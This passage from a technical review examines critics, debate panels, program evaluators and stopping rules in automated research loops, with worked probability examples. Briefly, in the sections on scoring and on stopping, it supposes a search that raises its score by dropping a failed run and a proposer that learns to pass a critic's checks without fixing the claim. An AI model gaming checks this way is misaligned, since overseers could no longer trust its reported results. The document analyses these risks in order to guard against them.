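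Experiments provide the strongest evidence, but researchers can misread their results. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of new materials. Other scientists later questioned whether A-Lab had identified the materials correctly. Such checks are also uncommon inside an AI system's own loop. Of the nine systems the survey classed as closing the research loop on their own, only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system was built before language-model agents existed.

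Testing critique directly would take many experiments. Suppose that 10% of uncriticised hypotheses are true and that critique doubles this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to test about 400 hypotheses, half of them criticised. Rediscovery would be a cheaper first test. Researchers could choose findings too recent for the model to have read about, run the system with and without critique on the same computing budget, and count how often each version reaches the right answer.

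## What changes when the critic can check the evidence?

A critic that can only argue cannot check what happened in the laboratory. Some loops let the critic search the literature, run code or read measurements, and others have a program score every proposal. Earlier studies of self-correction suggested that outside feedback matters, since models improved with an answer key but not by rereading their own answers. Researchers tested only one of the debate systems below with and without new searches. Removing the searches lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points, more than removing any other single part. But a single model call with retrieved papers did better than the whole debate. A program's scores are more dependable than a model's opinion, but they cover only what the program was written to measure.

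### Arguing about an effect and checking it

In a hypothetical example, a proposer claims that a new catalyst raises a reaction's average yield from 62% to 71%, and reports only these two averages. The critic objects that the runs with the catalyst may have been warmer, and the proposer replies that the chemists probably kept the temperature constant. They could continue for ten rounds without establishing the temperature.

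A critic with access to more information could do better:

| What the critic does | What it finds | What this means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the literature | Yields of this reaction vary by 8 points between batches of starting material | Much of the 9-point rise could come from the batch |
| Reruns the analysis | The average left out a failed run with a yield of 43% | The yields are 70%, 71%, 72% and 43%, so the average is 64% |
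| Reads the temperature log | The runs with the catalyst were 10 °C warmer | The catalyst may not have caused the rise at all |

Suppose a critic raises the temperature objection against 80% of wrong claims and 80% of right ones. In the earlier notation, a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by *d*/*f*, which here is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the objection leaves the odds unchanged even though it is reasonable. If the critic instead checks the logs and finds a temperature difference for 60% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones, finding one multiplies the odds by 12.

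Argument is still useful. The critic knew which log to read because of the objection, and a critic can also point out something in the available evidence that nobody has noticed. This is probably why criticism works better on proofs, where most of the evidence is in the text. Cited theorems are an exception, because their proofs are in other papers.

The three checks in the table also have limits. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for claims made by AI agents, so that a program can compare a reported measurement or quotation with its source. Unlike a model's judgement, this comparison gives the same result every time. But a match shows only that the claim agrees with its source. If a thermometer was faulty, its log and the claim can agree and both be wrong.

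### Debate over a fixed set of evidence

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a panel that could only argue. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat had to decide whether a given text supports a claim. One played a sceptic who looked for contradictions and gaps, one an advocate who accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and one a domain expert who checked that the text covered every part of the claim. Each copy first judged the claim alone, then read the others' arguments and could change its verdict. A fixed rule combined the three verdicts, usually by majority.

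The test used 1,950 examples from six datasets, and the panel judged each one six times, with the roles speaking in a different order each time. Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini judge:

| Dataset | What the judge has to check | Single judge | Panel | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Wikipedia claims after small factual edits | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed | Four claims at once, all of which need support | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
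| RAGTruth | Model answers based on retrieved documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| HaluEval | Answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
| WiCE | Detailed claims from Wikipedia | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims, against abstracts | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are statistically reliable. The gain on Composed means little in practice, because half of its examples are supported, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Both systems came close to doing this, as the single judge recognised 0.2% of the supported examples and the panel 3.8%.

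The panel and the single judge also ran on different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of debate, as Ji says. When a reasoning model served as the single judge, the panel's 8.5-point gain on VitaminC became a 1.3-point loss. That loss is hard to interpret because the panel may have changed too. The reasoning model scored 90.9%, 5.6 points above the panel's score in the table. A proper test would compare one GPT-5.5 Chat judge with three.

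Ji distinguishes two ways a second round could help. In *evidence expansion*, the second round brings in evidence or an independent inference that the first lacked. In *recalibration*, the panel becomes more or less willing to accept claims on the same evidence. Debate among copies of one model can't add a missing source, because every copy has read the same text and learned from the same training data.

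The second-round arguments added little. Ji measured how much each one differed in meaning from everything the panel had written in the first round, and the median was 0.068 on a scale where 0 means no difference. This is only suggestive, because a short correction such as "the study says 2019, not 2018" could score low and still change the verdict.

The panel's errors also seem to fit recalibration. On VitaminC, it recognised 76.4% of the supported claims, compared with 58.4% for the single judge, and rejected unsupported claims about equally well. On RAGTruth, it rejected more answers than the single judge did, both unsupported and supported. But these comparisons again involve two different models, so the differences could reflect GPT-5.5 Chat's tendencies rather than the debate.

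A better-controlled experiment kept the panel's model fixed and changed only its instructions. Ji tested seven rewritten versions on 120 new examples. The best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% by correcting seven examples on which the original panel had declined to decide, but this gain was not statistically significant after allowing for the number of versions tried. Every version, including the original, got the same 49 examples wrong. In 40 of these, the panel failed to recognise that the text supported the claim.

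The panel made those 40 errors by misreading the supplied text. It wasn't missing evidence, because the right answer depends only on that text. The roles often misread the same examples. The advocate's and the domain expert's errors correlated strongly on every dataset (0.67 to 0.93, where 1 means identical errors). The sceptic's errors were more independent on the two datasets where the panel did worse than the single judge, but the majority rule let the other two roles outvote the sceptic there.

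The discussion seems to have helped somewhat on WiCE, where accuracy was 83.6% when the copies could see the full history of earlier rounds and 78.8% when they could not. Overall, though, the study shows that a panel of copies of one model often fails to correct its own misreadings. Testing whether new evidence helps requires a task where the first search can miss something.

### New searches during a debate

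*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) tests debate as a way to check claims about COVID-19. In its system, PROClaim, GPT-5 mini argues for a claim and DeepSeek-V3.2 argues against it. The evidence comes from abstracts of COVID-19 papers published between 2020 and 2024.

Before the debate, the system searches for evidence on each side. In every round, each debater then names a gap in its evidence and proposes a new search, which another model refines. The system adds a passage only if it differs enough from those it already has:

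*novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any passage already in the pool*

A passage needs a novelty of at least 0.20 to enter the pool, so one with a similarity of 0.85 to an earlier passage, and therefore a novelty of 0.15, is left out. This keeps the pool from filling with near-copies. It may also exclude useful evidence, since "the drug reduced mortality" and "the drug did not reduce mortality" are very similar as text.

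After the first debate, the two models swap sides and debate again. Three other models then read both debates and vote as judges. Chowdhury and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and reran it on the same 120 claims, each labeled in the dataset as supported or refuted. The numbers of right answers in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

| System | Accuracy | Right answers, of 120 | Passages of evidence per claim |
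|---|---|---|---|
| Full PROClaim | 81.7% | 98 | 67.5 |
| No new searches during the debate | 74.2% | 89 | 37.5 |
| No second debate with sides swapped | 77.5% | 93 | 54.0 |
| One judge instead of three | 78.3% | 94 | 68.8 |
| No self-critique by the debaters | 80.8% | 97 | 81.5 |
| Plain debate with retrieval and one judge | 71.7% | 86 | 12.1 |
| One call to DeepSeek-V3.2 with retrieval | 80.0% | 96 | 18.5 |
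| One call to GPT-5 mini with retrieval | 85.8% | 103 | 19.3 |

The system got nine fewer right answers without the new searches, the largest drop from removing any single part. It got five fewer without swapping sides, though some of that drop may also be due to retrieval, because the second debate runs its own searches. It got four fewer without the two extra judges and one fewer without self-critique.

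These differences are uncertain. The version without new searches was also limited to three debate rounds instead of ten and lacked rules for ending a debate early, so retrieval may not account for all nine answers. The full system's 81.7% is a majority vote over three runs that individually scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. That 16-point spread is larger than the effect of removing any part of the system. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute some of the spread to how the system first divides each claim into smaller premises, which affects all later searches.

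In the last row of the table, a single call to GPT-5 mini, with less than a third of the evidence, got five more claims right than the full system, which used about 211,000 tokens per claim. This is the result least favorable to the debate. Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call lacks PROClaim's record of arguments and its test of whether the models argue consistently after swapping sides. Those features could help a person review the verdict, but they don't make it more accurate. GPT-5 mini was one of PROClaim's debaters but not one of its judges, so the judges may simply have been weaker models.

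Plain debate did worse than either single call, although all three used retrieval. It also had less evidence, though the paper gives an average of 12.1 passages in one place and 5.0 in another. A fair test of debate would give the debaters and the single model the same passages. The comparison also needs a single call without retrieval to show how much retrieval helped a model that did not debate.

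Agreement was again a poor guide to accuracy. Without new searches, the judges agreed more (κ rose from 0.47 to 0.60) while their accuracy fell. Chowdhury and colleagues call this an "epistemic bubble", in which judges agree because they have all seen the same limited evidence. However, agreement rose almost as much when the researchers removed self-critique, and accuracy barely changed, so higher agreement is not a reliable sign of lower accuracy either.

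### The judges' tilt towards "refute"

PROClaim's judges could call a claim supported, not supported or inconclusive. All three judges chose "not supported" or "inconclusive" too often. DeepSeek-R1 labelled many true claims "not supported", while Hermes 3 often labelled true claims "inconclusive". Qwen3-235B was the most balanced. Debates about false claims also ended 0.2 to 0.3 rounds sooner on average than debates about true ones. The PROClaim paper suggests that training has made the models cautious.

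The scoring partly hides this tilt. When the panel doesn't agree to refute a claim, PROClaim counts it as supported, by analogy with a court that acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove its case. An inconclusive verdict on a true claim counts as correct. The same rule accepts a false claim whenever the critic can't find enough evidence against it. Scientists usually put the burden of proof on the person making the claim, so a loop for new research would probably need the opposite default, and its accuracy could then be quite different from PROClaim's.

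A model also screens the new evidence before the debaters can use it. It gives each passage from the initial searches a relevance score and a credibility score between 0 and 1, and the system fully admits the passage only if the product of the two scores is above 0.5. A highly relevant abstract (0.9) with middling credibility (0.5) scores 0.45, so the system marks it as disputed. If the scores reflect the proposer's assumptions, a critic with access to a whole library can still get a one-sided selection of evidence.

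### When the loop checks proposals but not advice

In some loops, each proposal gets an objective score but nobody checks the critic's advice about what to try next. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied this in automated machine learning, where a system looks for the best way to predict an outcome from a table of data. (This is a different Du from the one who introduced debate between language models.)

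For each dataset, the researchers trained 96 combinations of model type, data preparation and settings in advance. The search could try eight of them, and after each try it received that combination's AUC on held-out validation data. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The search then returned the combination with the best validation score, and the researchers measured its AUC on separate test data.

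In the version with a critic, a language model read the results so far, commented on them and proposed the next combination to try, all in a single call. The version without a critic picked untried combinations at random, so it removed the model's choice as well as its criticism. The experiment therefore tests whether the model's guidance as a whole beats chance, but doesn't isolate the effect of the written criticism.

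With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. The gap was typically about 0.03, but on the Adult dataset the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. In one run, the model's feedback on the combination from the first round stayed positive while its new proposals got steadily worse. The loop never discards its best result, so these proposals couldn't undo earlier progress, but they used up tries that random search would have spent on better combinations.

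Stronger critics mostly did little harm or good. Across six datasets, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 0.001 below random search to 0.006 above it. Size alone did not prevent harm, since Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random search on five of the six. The smaller Llama's losses nearly disappeared on the three datasets with 20 tries among 250 combinations.

This test could reveal harm much more easily than benefit, because random search was already so good that even choosing the best combination every time would have raised AUC by less than 0.01. In five other settings, the same 8B model made little difference or helped slightly, including a gain of 0.007 on document retrieval. The results show that a critic can make a loop worse than random search, but not that it typically does.

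### When bad advice outweighs good advice

Du, Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain when a critic can help. It has three quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the critic gives good advice in a round.
- *m* is how many random tries a round of good advice is worth. If *m* = 3, the search gets the best of three randomly chosen options for the price of one.
- *β* is the probability that the advice is so bad that the round can't improve on the best result so far.

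In the remaining rounds, the critic does no better or worse than a random choice. A round of good advice is worth *m* random tries, a round of bad advice none and any other round one. The average value of a round is therefore

*qm + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β*

Random search gets exactly one try per round. The critic can help only if its average is higher, which requires

*q(m − 1) > β*

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. Take *q* = 0.3, *m* = 3 and *β* = 0.3. Then *q*(*m* − 1) is 0.6, well above 0.3, and a round with the critic is worth 1.3 random tries on average. Suppose each option is either good or bad, and half are good. A random try succeeds with probability 0.5. With good advice, the search gets a good option unless all three are bad, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The overall chance per round is

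*0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4625*

The critic makes the search worse, even though the condition holds. When half the options are good, the first is often good enough, so the second and third add nothing.

The result reverses if only 1% of options are good. A round with the same critic then succeeds about 1.3% of the time, compared with 1% for a random try. Over eight rounds, the critic raises the chance of finding a good option from 7.7% to 9.9%. New scientific hypotheses are probably closer to this case, since few of them are right. But the researchers did not measure *q*, *m* or *β* for any real critic, so the model explains how a critic could do harm but can't predict whether a particular one will.

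The model also implies that systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones. Du, Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the choices of a good search method. Replacing all of them with random choices lowered AUC by less than 0.005 on every dataset. Deliberately bad choices lowered it noticeably, but on the main datasets only when they replaced 60% to 90% of rounds. A critic with a consistent bias against the right kind of answer is therefore more dangerous than one that is often wrong at random.

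A simple safeguard was to ignore the critic for one round after any suggestion that failed to improve the result. Over six datasets, this raised the average from 0.005 below random search to slightly above it. The safeguard prevented most of the harm, but the loop then did only about as well as one with no critic.

### Programs that score every candidate

A loop can also work without a model critic if a program can score each candidate. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, FunSearch. The user writes a program that scores solutions. A language model then reads two of the better programs so far and writes a new one. The system runs the new program, discards it if it fails or gives an invalid result, and otherwise stores it with its score.

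One of the problems was to find large *cap sets*. Each point in a cap set is a list of numbers that can be 0, 1 or 2, and no three points may lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, and the experiments used about a million samples from the language model. So many failures would overwhelm a human reviewer, but a computer can reject them quickly. It can check all 22 million or so groups of three points in the 512-point set, so nobody has to trust the model's explanation.

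*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a later system that works in a similar way. It keeps a population of programs and has a language model alter the better ones. An evaluator, typically provided by the user, scores the results. Both systems depend on such an evaluator. If someone has to run an experiment by hand for each score, the loop can't test thousands of candidates.

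Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should show how good a candidate is, not merely whether it passes. They considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score a partly finished proof. Formal proof checkers can confirm a finished proof, but their rejections give the proposer little information about which attempt came closest.

### What a score leaves unchecked

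A score supports only the claim that the program tests. The check on the cap set proves that a valid set of 512 points exists, but showing that no larger set exists would need a separate proof.

The evidence is weaker when the program tests only a sample of cases. FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. On one set of simulated problems with 100,000 items each, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule called best fit. The rule worked on larger problems than those used to develop it, but these results don't guarantee that it will do well on items with a very different mix of sizes.

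The measure can also be wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. Specifying the goal was a large part of the research, and the system could not do it for them.

In the catalyst example, suppose a program scores each analysis by the average yield it reports. Dropping the failed run raises the score from 64 to 71, so the search would keep that analysis even though the catalyst is no better. The user could require every analysis to include all the runs, but only after noticing the problem. A model critic might help if it looked for ways to get a high score without answering the question. None of these studies tests a critic in that role.

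Even with a sensible measure, a loop that keeps the highest of many scores can overestimate the winner if the scores contain random error. Suppose 1,000 catalysts all have the same true yield, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the top-scoring catalyst will appear about 6.5 points better than it is. Searches for cap sets avoid this problem because counting points involves no random error. For a measured effect, someone has to test the winner again on data that the search never used.

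## When should the exchange stop?

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to overrate it. A loop that resubmits a claim until the critic accepts it has a similar problem, because every round gives a wrong claim another chance to pass. Stopping rules can limit this, but developers mostly use them to save compute. In the studies below, ending debates early often cut token use by two thirds or more but rarely made the answers more accurate. Only one rule caps false acceptances, and it needs hundreds of past runs in which someone checked the proposals against ground truth.

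### What each rule can detect

| Stopping rule | What ends the exchange | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | A preset count | Nothing about the claim | Any error that remains |
| First acceptance | The critic reports no error | Errors that the critic can find | Errors that the critic overlooks |
| Agreement | All participants give the same answer | Open disagreement | An error that they share |
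| Stable answers | The answers stop changing | Whether more rounds are likely to change the result | A wrong answer that nobody gives up |
| Statistical bound | The evidence for a proposal passes a threshold based on past runs | Scores that were typical of right proposals in the past | Which accepted claims are wrong, and whether new claims differ from past ones |

Only a fixed number of rounds lets developers know the cost in advance. This rule doesn't take into account how the exchange is going, but that may not matter if later rounds change little. In the Johns Hopkins and Merck study of hypotheses, for example, nearly all the measurable change came from the first round of critique.

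Models can reach stable answers without agreeing, as when three models split two to one in every round. They can also agree before their answers are stable, as when all three give the same answer in round one but split in round two. Whether the rule is to stop at agreement or at stability, it will end an exchange that has settled on a wrong answer.

Many systems stop when a critic approves the work or a retry limit is reached. *SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, analyses data, and writes and runs experiments. Its critic checks the work for accuracy, completeness and neutrality, then either passes it or asks for specific revisions. A human expert can review this verdict. If the system is running unattended, another agent checks the critic's claims against the project's files. The loop ends when the work passes or an agent has used up its retries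 (two by default). Lin and colleagues added the limit so that a critic that keeps rejecting the work can't stall the whole project.

A pass means the critic found nothing that needed another revision. If the retries run out, the critic was still objecting, so the developer should record the claim as undecided and not treat the last draft as finished.

### How false acceptances add up

In an invented example, each proposal is right with probability 0.2. The critic accepts a right proposal with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, and the loop stops at the first acceptance. In each round, the chance that the proposal is right and accepted is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance that it is wrong and accepted is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Wrong proposals therefore make up 0.08/0.24, or one third, of accepted proposals.

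This share stays the same however many rounds the loop allows, but the chance of ending with a wrong claim grows:

| Rounds allowed | Accepts a right claim | Accepts a wrong claim | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 37.4% | 18.7% | 43.9% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 31.2% | 6.4% |

The critic in this example is strong and catches 90% of wrong claims, but it still accepts a wrong claim in almost a third of the ten-round runs. A system that runs out of rounds shouldn't return its last draft, because only about 5% (0.04/0.76) of rejected proposals are right.

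The result is worse if every proposal is wrong, perhaps because the question is too hard for the proposer. Each round then has a 10% chance of accepting a wrong proposal, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Real loops are used on questions of varying difficulty. Suppose the proposer is always wrong on half of the questions and right 40% of the time on the other half. In round one, 20% of proposals are still right, and one third of acceptances are still wrong. But the loop soon finishes most of the questions the proposer can answer, so most of those that remain are ones it always gets wrong. By round five, 61% of new acceptances are wrong, and by round ten, 90% are. Over all ten rounds, 49% of acceptances are wrong. A late acceptance is therefore weaker evidence than an early one, and developers should record the round in which a claim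 passed.

The example also assumes that the proposer learns nothing from the critic. In practice, criticism may help the proposer produce correct proposals more often. It may also teach the proposer to pass the critic's checks without correcting the claim, which would raise the pass rate of wrong proposals.

### Requiring a second pass

One option is to accept a proposal only after it passes review more than once. Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline required repeated passes, and ProofCouncil sends any proof its first critic accepts to a fresh critic.

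If the two checks in the invented example are independent, a right proposal passes both with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and a wrong one with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The share of acceptances that are right rises from 67% to

*(0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.128/0.136 ≈ 94%*

Requiring more than one pass raises the average number of proposals needed for an acceptance from 4.2 to 7.4, and the share of correct proposals that are rejected from 20% to 36%.

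The gain is much smaller if the critic has a blind spot. Suppose 5% of wrong proposals always pass because they contain an error the critic never notices, and the other 95% pass with a probability of about 0.053. The average pass rate for wrong proposals is still 0.1, so on a single check this critic performs the same as the earlier one. But now about 5.3% of wrong proposals pass twice, and only 75% of acceptances are right.

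A third pass lowers the share of accepted proposals that are right to 72%, because errors the critic never notices pass every time, while right proposals fail one check in five. With independent checks, the share would have risen to 99%. Repeating a check helps only against errors that the critic sometimes catches. Rerunning the critic on claims known to be wrong would show how many errors are of this kind, which the average pass rate doesn't show.

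### Short debates and adaptive stopping

In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (September 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive stopping. In round one, eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answered each question independently. In every later round, each copy read the answers of two randomly chosen peers and answered again. The full debate lasted 14 rounds.

The researchers tested two adaptive rules. One stopped the debate when the majority answer had stayed the same through two consecutive updates. The other also required low uncertainty, which they calculated from how much the copies disagreed and how many had just changed their answers:

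*uncertainty = ½ × (disagreement, from 0 to 1) + ½ × (share of copies that changed their answer)*

The threshold was one third. As Wang and colleagues point out, this quantity measures disagreement and change, not correctness. The table gives averages over five tests:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| After 14 rounds | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| After 3 rounds | 77.3% | 12,400 |
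| When the majority answer is stable | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| When it is stable and uncertainty is low | 77.2% | 18,600 |

The early-stopping rules cut computing by 68% to 78%. The four accuracies were within 1.2 points of each other, and scores on individual tests had standard deviations of up to 5 points between runs, so these results don't show that stopping early improves accuracy.

Stopping at a fixed round used the fewest tokens partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. The adaptive rules needed two stable updates, so they could never stop before round three, and they could save tokens compared with running 14 rounds but not compared with running three. When Wang and colleagues cut the same debates off at different points, accuracy was close to its peak from round two to round five, so round three was not uniquely good.

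Stopping at round three also cut token use by 68% to 81% in all twelve comparisons, which covered four models, but its effect on accuracy varied. GPT-4.1's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 96.0% to 91.3% when its debates ended at round three. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in the study, scored higher at round three than at round 14 on all three of its tests. A round limit that works for one model and task may therefore be too low for another.

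### Testing whether the judges have settled

In the debates between judges described earlier, Hu and colleagues used both agreement and stability to decide when to stop. Each panel had seven copies of one model, and its debate on an item ended when all seven agreed. They used a separate statistical test to determine when further rounds no longer changed the overall results.

The test counts how many of the seven judges are right on each item in a dataset. After each round, it fits a smooth curve to these counts and measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves for that round and the previous one, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The debate stops if the gap is below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. The rule requires two rounds because stability can be temporary. On one dataset, the gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell below the threshold by round three, rose again and stayed below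 it only from round six.

Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, the test stopped debates after two to eight of a possible ten rounds. Compared with running all ten, stopping early lowered accuracy in 18 combinations and left it unchanged in the other four, but the largest loss was only 1.03 points.

As Hu and colleagues describe it, the test can't be used to decide when to stop debating a new scientific claim, because it needs an answer key to count the judges who are right and gives one stopping point for a whole dataset. Developers could run it on questions with known answers to choose a fixed number of rounds, then use that number for new claims if debates about them progress similarly.

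Stable verdicts can also be wrong. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of how well models judge answers, the seven judges soon tended to be either all right or all wrong. The stability test ended Gemini 2.0 Flash's debates after six rounds, when 67.7% of its verdicts were right.

### A sequential test of consensus

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tried to make a consensus score informative about correctness. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated a question, and after each round Claude Opus 4.6 also scored their agreement from 0 to 1. The stopping rule was a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

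The test compares two explanations for the scores. One is that the debate has reached a useful answer, and the other is that it hasn't. After each round, it adds

*log (probability of this score in a useful debate / probability of this score in an unhelpful one)*

to a running total. With a 5% limit on each type of error, the debate stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94, which means that one explanation makes the scores 19 times as probable as the other. In one of Morandi's simulated settings, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score of about 0.55 adds nothing. If the total reaches neither limit, the debate stops after eight rounds, and the system records that it ran out of rounds.

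To estimate the two probabilities, Morandi ran debates on 40 questions for each test and separated those that ended in right answers from those that ended in wrong ones. He then tried the rule on about 200 other questions from each test:

| Test | Method | Model calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Vote without debate | 3 | 99.0% |
| | Five rounds | 15 | 99.0% |
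| | Sequential test | 4.1 | 97.0% |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | Vote without debate | 3 | 94.4% |
| | Five rounds | 15 | 93.8% |
| | Sequential test | 32.0 | 94.2% |

On the maths problems, Morandi's sequential test used 73% fewer calls than five rounds of debate. On MMLU, it used 2.1 times as many, because it ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. The differences in accuracy between methods were not statistically significant on either set of questions. A single vote did as well as the other methods on both sets with the fewest calls, so the sequential test saved computing only compared with a debate that wasn't needed.

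The MMLU result shows what happens when agreement is unrelated to correctness. The average consensus score was 0.95 in calibration debates that ended in wrong answers and 0.93 in those that ended in right ones. The scores couldn't move the total far in either direction, so the test kept collecting more for as long as it could. Morandi treats this as a useful warning, since a developer can see from the calibration data that the score is uninformative. The sensible response would then be to stop early and use a vote.

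Even the maths result depends on limited calibration data. Five-round debates correctly answered 99% of the questions in the main test. If the 40 calibration questions were similar, very few debates, perhaps only one, ended in a wrong answer, which is hardly enough to estimate the scores of debates that go wrong.

The 5% error limits also assume that scores in successive rounds are independent, which isn't true of a debate. In Morandi's simulations, strong correlation between rounds raised the error rates from about 1.5% to about 7%. But those simulations assumed a judge whose scores separated the two kinds of debate well, unlike the MMLU judge's.

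### Deciding whether to debate at all

Skipping a debate saves more compute than stopping it early. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), one model answers a question, argues against its own answer and states its confidence in both positions. A small classifier then checks for signs of hesitation, using 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and readability, along with the stated confidence. If the classifier's score is below 0.7, three agents debate the question; otherwise, the system keeps the first answer.

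The researchers trained iMAD's classifier on two datasets and tested it on six others, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model. They report that iMAD reduced token use by up to 92% and improved accuracy by up to 13.5 percentage points, but these figures come from different comparisons. The 92% reduction is relative to a token-heavy debate among five agents on medical questions, while the 13.5-point gain is relative to a single answer on grade-school maths.

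The more relevant comparison is with holding the same three-agent debate every time. Skipping a debate raises accuracy if the debate would have made a right answer wrong, and lowers it if the debate would have corrected a wrong one. Fan and colleagues counted both cases, here as a percentage of all questions:

| Test | Tokens saved | Right answers protected | Corrections missed | Change in accuracy (points) |
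|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 68% | 4.9% | 4.8% | +0.1 |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 70% | 3.2% | 3.5% | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 70% | 11.3% | 2.9% | +8.4 |
| OKVQA (images and outside knowledge) | 67% | 2.8% | 2.3% | +0.5 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 60% | 5.3% | 4.9% | +0.3 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 57% | 3.6% | 2.2% | +1.4 |

The last column is the difference between the previous two, apart from rounding. The savings are large on every test. On five of the six, though, the corrections iMAD missed nearly offset or slightly outnumbered the mistakes it prevented, so accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points.

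One reason may be that the classifier was trained on labels showing whether the first answer was right, not whether a debate would have corrected it. A wrong answer isn't worth debating if the debaters would also get it wrong, but it got the same label as one they would have corrected.

The large gain on GSM8K calls for some caution. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 71.3% with a single answer, below the 76% or so that GPT-3.5 scored on the same test in 2023. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens by default, which may have cut off some answers. If so, some of the answers that the debate corrected, and some that it spoiled, could have been incomplete.

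iMAD also scored higher than a vote among five answers on all six tests and used fewer tokens. This is better evidence than most debate studies offer, but the vote may have been a weak baseline. The default temperature in the study was zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. If the researchers used that setting for the vote, it had little variety to work with.

### How to limit false acceptances

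None of the rules so far controls how often the loop accepts a wrong claim. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, October 2026) proposes one that does. It applies to loops in which a fast automatic check scores each proposal and a second check, too slow to run every time, provides the ground truth.

The user chooses a limit, such as 10%, on the average share of accepted proposals that are wrong. If the loop stops at its first acceptance, the limit applies to the chance that a run ends by accepting a wrong proposal. The method has four steps.

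The user collects complete past runs of the same loop and labels the proposal from every round by applying the expensive check. The user then uses one group of runs to measure the evidence for new proposals and another to tune the thresholds.

**Turn scores into evidence values.** For each round, the method estimates how much more typical the current score is of right proposals than of wrong ones. Call this ratio *L*. It then compares the new proposal's *L* with those of *N* past proposals from the same round that turned out to be wrong:

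*E = (N + 1) × L(new) / [L(new) + L(past 1) + … + L(past N)]*

The result is the evidence value, which statisticians call an e-value. For example, if the ratios of 99 wrong past proposals add up to 60 and the new proposal has a ratio of 15, then *E* = 100 × 15/75 = 20.

If the new proposal is wrong too, nothing distinguishes it in advance from the other 99. On average it accounts for one hundredth of the total, so *E* averages 1. For a wrong proposal, *E* can therefore reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be above 1. This limit holds even if the estimate of *L* is poor, though a poor estimate makes right proposals harder to recognise.

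Splitting a 10% error budget evenly over 50 rounds gives each round 0.2%. To be the only accepted proposal, a candidate then needs an evidence value of at least 1/0.002 = 500. A wrong proposal will reach 500 in a given round at most 0.2% of the time, so the chance of this happening in any of the 50 rounds is at most 10%. This holds even if the rounds are dependent and the proposer learns from every earlier score. The threshold is lower when several proposals qualify together, because one wrong proposal is then a smaller share of those accepted.

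**The thresholds can be loosened as far as past runs allow.** The thresholds above are often too strict to be useful. An evidence value can't exceed *N* + 1, so with 100 past runs the maximum is 101, and no proposal can reach a threshold of 500 on its own. Hegazy and colleagues therefore replay the loop on the second group of labelled runs with looser thresholds. They pick a setting that keeps the average error within the limit even if the new run turns out as badly as possible.

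With 100 tuning runs, a 5% limit and one acceptance per run, at most four of the tuning runs can end in a false acceptance. Counting the new run as a fifth false acceptance gives 5/101, just under 5%. If no setting meets the limit, the loop accepts nothing.

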